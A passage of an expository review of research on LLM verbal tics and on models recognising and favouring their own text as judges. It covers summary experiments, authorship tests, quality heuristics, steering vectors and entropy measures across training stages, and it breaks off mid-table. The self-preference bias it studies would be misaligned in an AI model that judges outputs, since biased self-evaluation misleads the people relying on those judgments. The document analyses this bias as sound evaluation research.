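Goblins were still appearing in ChatGPT in May. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) describes a long conversation about a presentation. The model blamed a conversion problem on a "file-format goblin" and later mentioned the same goblin again. An assistant's earlier words are part of its input, so the first goblin in a conversation may make another more likely. The article's writer eventually added a ban on goblins to his ChatGPT settings.

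### Similar habits in newer models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", but the main published findings about GPT-6's style concern other habits. As *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) points out, most academic studies of such habits cover earlier generations of models. Some of the newest counts come from a marketing firm, Graphite. Its researchers gave models only summaries of 10,000 articles from before ChatGPT, asked them to write the articles, and compared how often each phrase appeared in the human and model versions.

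Druck (2026) reports in *AI Tells* that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88 percent less often than the human writers and well-known signs of AI writing 29 percent less often, but told readers what something is *not* 12 times as often. An update covered by Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite* found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, which used 99 percent fewer em dashes than Opus 5 but wrote "this matters" 116 times as often as people did. According to Druck, developers remove the most obvious tics, others appear, and the total stays roughly the same.

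These counts can't show whether a reward, reused answers or something else produced the newer habits. OpenAI could trace "goblin" because it had the model's training samples, their scores and the fine-tuning data, while Graphite had only the finished models' writing.

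## The 2024 summary experiment that linked recognition to preference

OpenAI's goblin loop could run without any model recognising its own writing. The third and fourth links of the chain concern models that do recognise their own writing and then favour it. Research on that connection usually starts with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) experimented with news summaries. They wanted to know whether a model that prefers its own text does so because it recognises the text as its own.

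### Two questions about news summaries

The team took 1,000 articles from each of two standard datasets, XSUM (BBC News) and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, summarised the same articles. The models wrote one sentence of at most 30 words for each XSUM article and three or four short lines for each CNN/DailyMail article. The researchers removed bullet points and standardised the punctuation so that formatting would not reveal who wrote each summary.

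In the pairwise test, a model was given an article and two unlabelled summaries, one of them its own, and answered "1" or "2". The researchers asked which summary it had written and, in a separate prompt, which it preferred. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. Models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers repeated each question with the order swapped and averaged the results. If a model gives its own summary a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the score is 0.6. A score of 0.5 means no recognition on the first prompt and no preference on the second.

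In the single-text test, the model saw one summary and either said whether it had written it or rated it from 1 to 5. The rating was an average weighted by probability, so a model split evenly between 3 and 4 gave 3.5. To make these results comparable with the pairwise ones, the team divided the model's score for its own summary by the sum of its scores for both summaries:

$$\text{self-preference} = \frac{s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{own}} + s_{\text{other}}}$$

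If GPT-4 gives its own summary a score of 3 and Claude 2's summary a score of 2, its self-preference is 3/(2+3) = 0.6, and the share for Claude 2's summary is 2/(2+3) = 0.4. Panickssery and colleagues gave only the 0.4 in a post summarising the work, and a reader asked whether it should be 0.6.

The recognition score uses the same division, so it does not show how often a model identifies summaries as its own. GPT-4's average confidence that it had written a summary was below 0.2 for every source, including itself, while Llama 2's was between 0.71 and 0.73 for every source. A model with a confidence of 0.04 for its own summary and 0.01 for a human one would get a recognition score of 0.8, even though it would answer that it had written neither.

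### Scores before fine-tuning

| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSUM | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Preference, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| Preference, CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

These pairwise scores are averaged over all the alternative sources. Only GPT-4 clearly recognised its own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues report that all three models beat chance, but the averages for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 across the two collections are only about 0.51. Llama 2 mostly chose by position, reversing its choice in 89 percent of cases when the order of the summaries changed, compared with 58 percent for GPT-3.5 and 25 percent for GPT-4.

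To check whether GPT-4 scored its own summaries highly only because they were better written, the team hired 20 people with humanities degrees to make 900 comparisons between the models' summaries. They chose GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's 57 percent of the time and over Llama 2's 63 percent. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries more strongly than the human judges did, so quality alone probably doesn't explain its preference.

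However, the reported comparisons didn't include the human summaries, against which all three models showed the strongest self-preference. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that the CNN/DailyMail summaries are adapted from bullet points on the news sites, and the XSUM ones from the bold sentences that open BBC articles. Neither kind was written as a careful summary for a test, and their annotators rated both below the output of most automatic systems. For relevance, the XSUM summaries averaged 3.00 out of 5, while those by an early instruction-trained version of GPT-3 averaged 4.28. A model that prefers its own text to such summaries may be judging correctly.

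In the single-text ratings, GPT-4's self-preference depended on whose summaries its own were compared with. On XSUM, it was 0.596 against human summaries, equivalent to rating its own 4 and the human ones 2.7. Against GPT-3.5's summaries it was 0.51, equivalent to ratings of 4 and about 3.8. The models also tended to rate one another's summaries above the human ones. Much of the effect could therefore be a shared preference for model-written text, or for better summaries, rather than for the model's own.

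Panickssery and colleagues also report that the two self-preference scores for each pair of models add up to more than 1, which they take as another sign of bias. If both models judged the summaries the same way, a score of 0.7 for one would mean 0.3 for the other. A total above 1 means that each model rates its own summaries more favourably than the other model rates them. The researchers infer that both models must prefer their own summaries on some articles, but this doesn't strictly follow from averaged confidences. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.2 on every article, they would add up to 1.1, yet both models would always prefer the first model's summary.

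### Training the models to recognise themselves

To test whether recognition affects preference, the researchers changed the models' ability to recognise their own summaries and measured whether their preference for those summaries changed too. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 2, 10 or 500 examples of the pairwise recognition question, each with the correct answer. These examples identified the model's own summary but did not indicate which summary was better. The researchers then asked the recognition and preference questions about 500 articles the models had not trained on.

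Training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries also increased its preference for them. After training on 500 XSUM examples, its recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.535 to 0.896 and its preference score from 0.582 to 0.898. Both scores also rose on CNN/DailyMail, recognition from 0.481 to 0.738 and preference from 0.431 to 0.75. When the researchers plotted recognition against preference for all the fine-tuned versions, the points lay roughly along a straight line.

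The team also compared the answers pair by pair, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, tau rose from 0.41 before training to 0.74 after training on the 500 XSUM examples. The model became more likely to prefer the summaries it most confidently identified as its own.

Llama 2 adds little to this evidence because its published figures conflict. One version, trained on CNN/DailyMail to always answer "1", should score 0.5 on everything. But one table lists its recognition score on CNN/DailyMail as 0.949. In another, swapping the order of the two summaries reverses its choice in 97.6 percent of pairs, which would limit the score to about 0.75. The paper also says that Llama 2 reached over 90 percent accuracy after training on 500 examples, but its highest pairwise recognition score after that training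 is 0.793. The case for a causal link therefore rests mainly on GPT-3.5, since the team did not fine-tune GPT-4.

### What the control tasks leave open

Fine-tuning on any task might change a model's preferences, so the researchers also trained versions to say which summary was longer, had more vowels or was more readable by a standard formula. They trained one more to always answer "1" and another to answer at random. All of these versions fell along the same line when self-preference was plotted against self-recognition, which the team takes as evidence that fine-tuning itself had not distorted the result.

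The last two controls provide little evidence about the link between recognition and preference, because a model that always answers "1" or guesses will score 0.5 on both questions once the two orders are averaged. The length task is more informative. After GPT-3.5 was trained on that task with CNN/DailyMail, its recognition score on the dataset fell from 0.481 to 0.169 and its preference score fell from 0.431 to 0.188.

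The model had probably learned to choose the longer summary whatever the question was. If its own summary were the longer one in a sixth of the pairs, this would produce a score of about 0.17 on both questions. A model that can't recognise its own text scores 0.5, but this one usually picked the wrong summary, so it would be misleading to call the result a loss of recognition.

Recognition training could have had a similar effect. The recognition and preference prompts have the same layout, with an article, two numbered summaries and a request to answer only "1" or "2". A model that has learned to pick its own summary with this layout might do so even when the question changes. On XSUM, the recognition and preference scores look suspiciously similar, differing by no more than 0.034 in any fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. Larger gaps would be likely if recognition were just one influence on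 preference.

In the first version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues answer a related objection. They argue that if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, then wordiness is part of how recognition works rather than a rival explanation for the link between recognition and preference. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address the possibility that the fine-tuned model ignores the difference between the questions.

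The single-text ratings are a better test because they require a different kind of answer from the recognition training. After training on the 500 XSUM examples, GPT-3.5's self-preference on XSUM rose from 0.528 to 0.753 against human summaries, from 0.503 to 0.581 against Llama 2's, and from 0.499 to 0.598 against Claude 2's. Recognition training therefore did more than teach the model which number to pick.

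The ratings also show a weaker link between self-recognition and self-preference than the straight-line fit suggests. Readability training on XSUM raised self-preference against human summaries to 0.617, although it taught the model nothing about authorship. After recognition training on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5's self-preference on XSUM rose to 0.658 against human summaries but stayed between 0.498 and 0.525 against other models' summaries.

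### Reverse causation and swapped labels

The influence could also run the other way, with a model identifying its summaries more easily because fine-tuning had made them better. To check this, the researchers had models compare summaries written after fine-tuning with summaries by the original versions. They left out some runs in which fine-tuning had damaged the writing, including some whose summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2". In the remaining runs, the average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, so the writing had not improved.

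This rules out one form of reverse causation, but a model could still be using a quality heuristic, identifying a summary as its own because it already rates that summary highly. GPT-4's scores before fine-tuning are compatible with that explanation and with a preference for low-perplexity text.

In the last experiment, the team added the name of the source after each summary, either correctly or with the two names swapped, and asked the model which summary it preferred. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference score for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it tended to choose whichever summary carried its name. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The swap had much less effect on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4's score was still 0.89 with swapped labels.

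The XSUM result shows that a belief about authorship can affect a model's choice. But the label supplies that belief, so the model doesn't need to recognise anything from the text. GPT-4 might also favour a summary labelled "GPT-4" because it associates the name with good work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided model names and still found that labels had an effect. The CNN/DailyMail result suggests that GPT-4 preferred something in the text itself, whether that was quality, familiarity or a style it recognised.

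### How far the result reaches

Training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries can make it favour them, but it is uncertain how general this effect is. The 32 fine-tuned versions all come from two models, so they are far from 32 independent pieces of evidence, and both models are very weak by current standards. The paper reports no error bars or significance tests for its main scores. Its first version says the experiments support the causal hypothesis "without fully validating it", and the final version still says the correlation alone doesn't prove the hypothesis.

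All the texts were also short news summaries, and the models may behave differently on other tasks. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 recognised its own text more accurately than GPT-4, which scored below 50 percent. St. Amand and colleagues later found again that recognition training can increase self-preference, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, disputed the evidence that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own summaries.

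The experiment supports the claim that recognition leads to preference. Its main limitation here is that it doesn't test whether ordinary training on model-written text would produce either one. Every fine-tuning example labelled which of two summaries was the model's own. Web pages and rephrased textbooks carry no such label, and a model trained to predict their words isn't directly trained to identify who wrote them.

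## Twenty-one models asked which text is theirs

In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 was the only model that clearly recognised its own summaries before fine-tuning. Later work has not settled how common this ability is. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a paper on how models describe their own behaviour, still treats the question as contested, even though separately trained classifiers can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text. Much of the disagreement comes from three studies that tested recognition in very different ways.

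### Three tests with conflicting results

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell their own text from human text. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused the test and describes its design. A model continues a text from its first 128 characters, and the testers pair its continuation with the human original. In one version, the model has to pick the continuation it wrote. In the other, it sees one pair sorted by author and has to sort a new pair the same way. Several models beat chance, though *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the results as mixed.

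A model could pass either version of the test without recognising its own style. In the first version, the alternative is always human-written, so the model only has to tell AI text from human text. In the sorting version, it only has to match each new text to the old ones it resembles.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, compared models with one another instead, using a test modelled on the security questions companies use to check customers' identities. Each of ten models wrote questions meant to help it tell its own answers from those of other models. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each had to pick its own answer out of two, three or five. The team removed answers that named a model or its developer, and collected more than 45,000 choices from each model.

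Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30 percent of the time, well below chance. Weaker models generally picked stronger models' answers, while strong models picked their own. The results were similar when the team instead asked the models which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were choosing the best answer, whoever had written it.

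They suggest that preference training could cause this. It teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so the model may treat any such answer as one it could have written. If different developers' human raters have similar tastes, different models would also agree about which answers are best.

Some answers were easy to recognise because they contained a partial refusal. When asked for a happy childhood memory, Llama 3 70B explained that it was a digital assistant without a childhood, then made up a memory. With answers limited to 100 words, it picked its own 88 percent of the time when they contained a partial refusal and 67 percent of the time when they had no refusal or introductory remark. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 75 and 62 percent. Both models were still above chance on the plain answers, but they were among the stronger models in the group, so they could have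 done this by picking the better answer.

*Know Thyself?* reports the most negative results, from newer models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. When asked to name the author of each text, the models were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They attributed 94.0 percent of the short texts and 97.7 percent of the long ones to the GPT or Claude families, which had written 40 percent of the texts.

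But a model can recognise its own style and still name the wrong author if it gets its own name wrong. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name, on the grounds that OpenAI had not released such a model. When asked who it was, GLM-4.5 answered "Claude" in half of the trials. The models were also unreliable at recognising other models' styles. GPT-5 took the phrase "not merely X but Y" in a text by Gemini as a sign of Claude, although Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model.

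The researchers also asked each model whether it had written a given text, which avoids the problem of names. Each model wrote only a tenth of the texts, so one that always answered "no" would be right 90 percent of the time. The models averaged 82.1 percent on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones. These averages are lower, but they can't rule out a modest ability to recognise their own texts. A model that claimed half of its own texts and a quarter of everyone else's would score only 72.5 percent, even though it claimed its own at twice the rate.

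Some models may have recognised their own text more often than their answers showed, because they were reluctant to answer "yes". DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never said a text was theirs, and in one case GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea.

### How the test format changes the score

St. Amand and colleagues varied the test's design to see whether design differences could explain the conflict. They used 21 models from seven developers, and 13 of the models took part in every version. Three models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 24 configurations. The models responded to 250 requests of four kinds: summaries of how-to articles, general chat, programming problems, and sensitive questions such as how to fake a bank statement.

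In the pairwise test, a model received a request with two responses and had to pick the one it had written. In the single-text test, it received one response and had to label it as its own or not, after being told that the response would be its own half of the time. The responses appeared either in the user's message or as the assistant's earlier replies in the conversation.

Models generally did better with two texts than with one. A simple model that Davidson and colleagues use for their own test helps to explain why. Suppose each text gets a score for how much it seems like the model's own. The scores vary randomly around 0 for other authors' texts and around $X$ for the model's own, with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the model's own text scores higher than another author's is

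$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If $X$ is 1, the model picks its own text 76 percent of the time.

With a single text, the model also needs a cut-off above which it claims the text as its own. The best cut-off for this $X$ is 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 69 percent when half the texts are the model's own. A higher cut-off makes the model claim fewer texts. At 2.5, it accepts only 7 percent of its own texts and rejects 99 percent of the others, for an average of 53 percent. The same ability can therefore produce a score of 76, 69 or 53 percent.

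Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.0 80B ranked first and third in the pairwise test but eighth and twelfth in the single-text test, where most models scored close to 50 percent. St. Amand and colleagues average a model's accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on the others, so a model that always says "no" scores 50 percent rather than 90.

*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on single texts, and they did no better, averaging 39 to 49 percent accuracy. The team then used labelled examples to infer authorship from the models' internal states, and edited those states so that the models' answers matched the inferred authorship. Average accuracy rose to between 66 and 88 percent, so the internal states held some information about authorship that the models had not used in their original answers.

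Results also depend on who wrote the comparison texts. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct confidently recognised its own news summaries when shown them one at a time, and almost never mistook human-written ones for its own. But St. Amand and colleagues estimated a score of only 52.5 percent for Llama 3.1 70B at telling its own single texts from those of comparable models. The two tests also used different tasks and prompts, but it makes sense that a chatbot's writing is easier to tell from a person's than from another chatbot's, since chatbots share much of their training data and methods.

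Accuracy was typically lower, and differed less between comparisons, when the responses appeared as the assistant's earlier replies. St. Amand and colleagues don't isolate the reason. Text in the assistant's turn is normally the model's own, and this strong cue may make the model less likely to attribute the text to someone else. In the pairwise test, both texts carry that cue, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

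The type of task had a less consistent effect. Qwen 3.0 80B recognised its own summaries about 95 percent of the time in the pairwise test. Most of the reasoning models did best on the sensitive questions, while Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3.5 fell below chance on them. When shown single texts, Claude Opus 4.1 did well on every kind except code.

Some of these differences may come from features that have little to do with style. The summary prompt asked for something "very long and detailed", which models could interpret very differently, and the team did not control for length or correctness. They cite an earlier study in which Llama 3 8B was worse at recognising its own text when the texts were similar in length.

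### Claiming the better text

Design choices explain only part of the variation. St. Amand and colleagues also found strong evidence of the quality heuristic that Davidson and colleagues described.

They measured quality with ratings from Arena, the model-comparison site, which calculates them from people's votes. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64 percent of their contests. For each comparison, the team subtracted the author's rating from the judge's and fitted a straight line:

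$$y = \beta x + \alpha_g$$

Here $y$ is the judge's accuracy, $x$ is the rating gap, and $\beta$ is the change in accuracy per point of the gap. Each combination of judge and task, $g$, has its own starting level, $\alpha_g$, so $\beta$ is estimated from differences in the same judge's accuracy across authors within a task.

In the pairwise test with responses in the user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge's rating exceeded the other model's. An average judge picked its own text about 60 percent of the time against an equally rated model. The linear fit gives 75 percent against a model rated 100 points lower and 45 percent against one rated 100 points higher. Across the four formats, the rating gap explains 23 to 34 percent of the variation in accuracy within a judge and task ($R^2$).

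The scores below 50 percent are the most informative, because difficulty in telling two styles apart should only lower accuracy to 50 percent. A judge that scores lower must be picking the other model's text for some other reason, probably its quality. Style might still explain some of the upward slope, since a weaker author's text might be easier to distinguish from the judge's.

With two texts, how often a judge rated its own responses as better closely predicted its recognition score, with an $R^2$ between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the task. This alone could also mean that the models recognised their own text and then favoured it. With one text, the relationship was weaker, with an $R^2$ between 0.04 and 0.75, partly because all the scores were closer to 50 percent.

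The quality heuristic can also explain the attributions in *Know Thyself?*. In their written reasoning, four of the models often associated good writing with GPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that makes this association will pick the better of two texts when asked which is its own, and so claim too many texts. When it has to choose the author from a list of names, it may credit a well-known rival instead, and so claim too few.

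### What is left at equal ratings

If quality alone explained accuracy, a judge should score 50 percent against an equally rated author. St. Amand and colleagues used the fitted line to estimate each judge's accuracy at a rating gap of zero, for every configuration except Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no Arena rating.

| Test | Fitted above 50% at equal ratings | Whole 95% interval above 50% | Average fitted accuracy | Rise per 100 rating points |
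|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts, in the user's message | 21 of 23 | 17 of 23 | 59.9% | 15 points |
| One text, in the user's message | 19 of 23 | 19 of 23 | 54.0% | 6 points |
| Two texts, as assistant replies | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 59.8% | 9 points |
| One text, as an assistant reply | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 51.6% | 5 points |

The slopes for single texts are smaller partly because half of each score comes from the judge's accuracy on its own texts, which doesn't depend on who wrote the others.

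Most models therefore do somewhat better than the rating gap predicts, and a few do much better. In the main pairwise test, Qwen 3.0 80B reaches 78 percent at equal ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning 72 percent. DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.1 405B are at about 52 percent. Some models do better when the text is placed in the assistant's turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from 54 to 69 percent in the pairwise test, and Opus 4.1 from 72 to 79.

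The intervals understate the uncertainty in these estimates, because the calculation treats the comparisons as independent even though many judges faced the same authors. An Arena rating also averages over many kinds of request, so two models with equal ratings may not be equally good at code. When the team kept only comparisons between models rated within 20 points of each other, some models stayed above chance, but few comparisons were left, and many of them were between models from the same developer.

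A deeper problem with treating the remainder as recognition is that equal Arena ratings only mean that people like the two models' answers about equally, and the judge may still prefer its own. If it does, perhaps because its own answers are less surprising to it, and it claims whichever text it rates higher, it will score above 50 percent without recognising anything. Predicting the judge's authorship answers from its own quality ratings of the same texts, and then examining what remains, would separate preference from recognition more cleanly than Arena ratings can.

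Every version of the test also showed the model the original request, which pages in a web crawl usually lack. Even Qwen's 78 percent in a pairwise test is therefore weak evidence of how well it would pick out its own writing in a crawl.

### Training models to claim a text

In the last set of experiments, St. Amand and colleagues trained models to recognise text and looked at what else changed. They fine-tuned three fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B, on about 100 labelled examples for each kind of task. As in the 2024 experiment, the examples were labelled for authorship but not quality.

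Training in one format generally improved recognition in the others, but the gains varied widely. When Qwen trained on chat responses in the other three formats, its accuracy in the main pairwise test rose by an average of 56 percentage points, while GPT-OSS 20B's rose by 2. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, Qwen must have started at 44 percent or lower, so part of its gain came from reversing an existing tendency to pick the other model's text.

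Recognition also carried over between kinds of task, though less reliably. After pairwise training on other tasks, Llama's accuracy on the sensitive questions rose by an average of 54 points, while Qwen's fell by 28. Transfer to code was weak or negative for two of the three models.

The trained models also rated their own response as better more often, with a median increase of 25 points when shown two texts and 7 when shown one. The pairwise result has the same weakness as its 2024 counterpart. The questions about authorship and quality look so alike that a model might just keep picking the text it had learned to pick.

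Results from a ranking task make this less likely. The team used the trained models as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. Each judge ranked its own original model's answers alongside those of the other models. After pairwise training on chat, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and Qwen by 0.45. After training on single texts, the shifts were 0.14 and 0.37. They were weaker and less consistent when the training used other tasks or placed the text in the assistant's turn. The team did not check whether training made the rankings more or less accurate.

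Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, as learning to recognise its own text did not make it a more biased judge on this benchmark. Its own answers fell in the rankings after five of its seven training runs, even though it had become 31 points more likely to choose its own text in pairwise questions about quality. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that the drop may be noise, or that Llama, the smallest model, had trouble applying a two-way choice to a longer ranking.

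In the most informative runs, the team trained a model to claim text it had not written. After GPT-OSS 20B learned to identify Qwen 3.0 30B's responses as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. Qwen, trained to claim the responses of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, moved that model's answers up by 0.33 places. If recognition training only made models more sensitive to style in general, they would have no reason to favour the particular text they had learned to claim.

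This is consistent with a model favouring text it believes it wrote, but doesn't prove that it does. Training also marked one model's style as the right answer hundreds of times, which might raise that style's ranking whatever the question was. A further control could settle this by training GPT-OSS on the same texts with the question "Which response did Qwen write?" If Qwen's answers rose just as far in the rankings, the belief about authorship wouldn't be needed to explain the rise.

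The false labels also show that a model can develop this kind of preference for another developer's model, which matters for models such as Motif 3. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that models might learn recognition incidentally during post-training on related tasks, but all of their own training runs taught it directly.

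## Llama and OLMo models before and after post-training

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested Llama 3 8B before and after post-training to find out how a chatbot could learn to recognise its own text without the labelled examples that St. Amand and colleagues used. (Nina Panickssery, the second author, is not the Panickssery who led the 2024 summary experiment.) G. and Lindsey later followed a larger model, OLMo-3 32B, through each stage of its training.

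### Llama 3 8B as a base model and as a chatbot

Ackerman and Panickssery had the model summarise news stories, answer questions about Wikipedia articles, and continue passages from sources including Reddit and the EU's AI Act. They then showed it one text at a time, with the source material and the writing instructions, and asked whether it had written the text. Their score is how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human one, so chance is 50 percent. A general bias against answering "Yes", which lowered some scores in *Know Thyself?*, doesn't affect this measure.

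| Texts | Chat model, with context | Base model, with context | Chat model, text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News highlights (CNN/DailyMail) | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSUM) | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Answers drawn from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| Continuations of passages | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |
| Answers to Quora questions | not reported | not reported | 62.3% |

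With context, the chat model beat chance on every kind of text except the Wikipedia answers, while the base model was at chance on all of them. But the chat model's ability was modest. Under the simple model Davidson and colleagues use, a score of 65.8 percent corresponds to about 61 percent accuracy when the chat model answers yes or no for each text using the best possible cut-off.

The condition in the last column is the closest to reading a web page. There, the chat model could no longer recognise its short summaries, and did significantly worse than chance on the one-sentence ones. It still scored 62 to 66 percent on the much longer continuations and Quora answers. The alternative was always human writing, though, as in the test by Laine and colleagues.

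Length explained part of the results. In a separate test with two texts side by side, the chat model's news summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones, and the model used length as a clue to which was its own. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same number of characters, the model could still tell its own writing from human writing, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its own from other chatbots'.

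The base model also used length, but it labelled longer summaries as someone else's although its own were longer. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model had learned during post-training that it tends to be wordy. The Wikipedia answers make this less convincing. There the human texts were longer, and the chat model did better once trimming had removed the length difference, so it seems to have been labelling longer texts as its own whether or not it had written them. The quality heuristic would have the same effect if the model rated longer answers as better.

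Llama's base model could barely tell its own texts or the chat model's from human ones, although the chat model has a more distinctive style. This makes it less likely that the base model failed to recognise its own texts only because they were so similar to human writing.

The chat model did not seem to rely on perplexity either. Its own continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99 percent of pairs, so it could have identified its own text almost every time by choosing the more predictable one. But the correlation between perplexity and the model's choices was no stronger than 0.16 in any comparison, and it was close to zero in comparisons with human texts.

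### An internal direction that changes authorship claims

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the part of the model's internal activity that corresponds to "I wrote this". They took 290 pairs of texts that the chat model had judged correctly, averaged its activations for its own texts and for the human ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This difference is a direction, a pattern of numbers that researchers can add to the activations or remove from them. They also subtracted anything related only to answering "A", "Yes" or "I".

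Adding this direction about halfway through the network made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. For example, the unaltered model guessed that a journalist had written a news item about election lawsuits, but with the direction added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" The same change made it identify itself as Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot, so the direction affects more than claims of authorship.

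Forcing a model to claim a text as its own doesn't show how it normally decides, so the researchers removed the direction at the point where the model answers. The model's average probability of claiming a text fell from about 50 percent to under 30, regardless of who wrote the text. Removing the direction from the text being judged had a much weaker effect. It lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer in only 53 to 58 percent of trials, where 50 would mean no effect. The direction appears to represent the model's decision more than the evidence for it.

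In both the base and chat versions, the direction was more active when the model read the chat model's texts than when it read human ones, but this activity was related to the answer only in the chat version. Post-training may therefore have connected existing information about style to a claim about authorship.

That information may be quite general, since the texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and supportive, while those that activated it least were rude or technical. A model that labels any text that sounds like a friendly assistant as its own would often mislabel other chatbots' writing. This fits the model's poor results at telling its writing from theirs once the texts were the same length.

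### Output entropy on a model's own answers

Asking a base model whether it wrote something has a drawback, since nobody has trained it to answer questions about itself. G. and Lindsey avoided this problem by measuring output entropy, which doesn't require the model to answer such questions. As the opening section described, each of their five assistant models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Because this held for all five, the result can't be due to one model's prose being the easiest to predict. When Llama-3.1-70B's base model was given the same texts, its entropy was not distinctively low on the chat model's answers.

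G. and Lindsey placed the answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or in plain text with no chat markers. Llama's chat version had lower entropy on its own answers in all three positions, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The pattern also held when they told all five models to write and read as a pirate or as a scientist.

The effect grows with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms, and a gap of 0.4 nats means that a model has about 1.5 times as many effective choices for the next token when reading another model's text as when reading its own. However, each size class contained only two or three models from different families, so the models differed in more than size.

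G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition because the model predicts its own text differently from other text, whether or not it could name the author.

### OLMo after each stage of training

OLMo-3 32B comes with published checkpoints, or saved copies, from each stage of training. G. and Lindsey compared each checkpoint's entropy on its own text with its entropy on answers from the five assistant models:

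- The base model showed no gap.
- After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo had lower entropy on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere its entropy on its own text was higher than on the other models' answers.
- After preference training, the advantage appeared in all three positions.
- Reinforcement learning widened the gap, most strongly outside the assistant's turn.

The change at preference training is the most relevant to a web crawl, because web pages have no assistant's turn. A checkpoint trained only through supervised fine-tuning would not have shown the effect on plain text.

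OLMo's training recipe makes it unlikely that the model learned its own style in the early stages by training on its own answers, which is the explanation Ackerman and Panickssery suggest for Llama. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3* that, for the version trained to reason step by step, the preferred answers in preference training came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. OLMo's own answers became training material in reinforcement learning, after the gap had appeared.

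G. and Lindsey found this surprising and offer only a tentative explanation. Training that adjusts only the assistant's side of the conversation may make a model more confident when it writes that side. Its confident answers would then contain few surprising tokens, which would make its later predictions even more confident.

OLMo's own style may also be partly Qwen3's. The five comparison models included an older Qwen model, Qwen-2.5-72B, but no Qwen3 model. If OLMo's entropy were as low on Qwen3's answers as on its own, calling the effect self-recognition would be misleading.

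### How much of the familiarity is specific to one family

Both OLMo's own text and the model reading it change at each stage, and post-training might simply make the text easier for any model to predict. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) separated the effects of these two changes using 1,389 very short stories by two smaller model families, OLMo-2 7B and Zephyr 7B. For each story, they measured the average surprise per token under the family's final model and subtracted the average under its base model. A negative result means that post-training made this kind of story easier for the model to predict.

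| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.434 | +0.243 |
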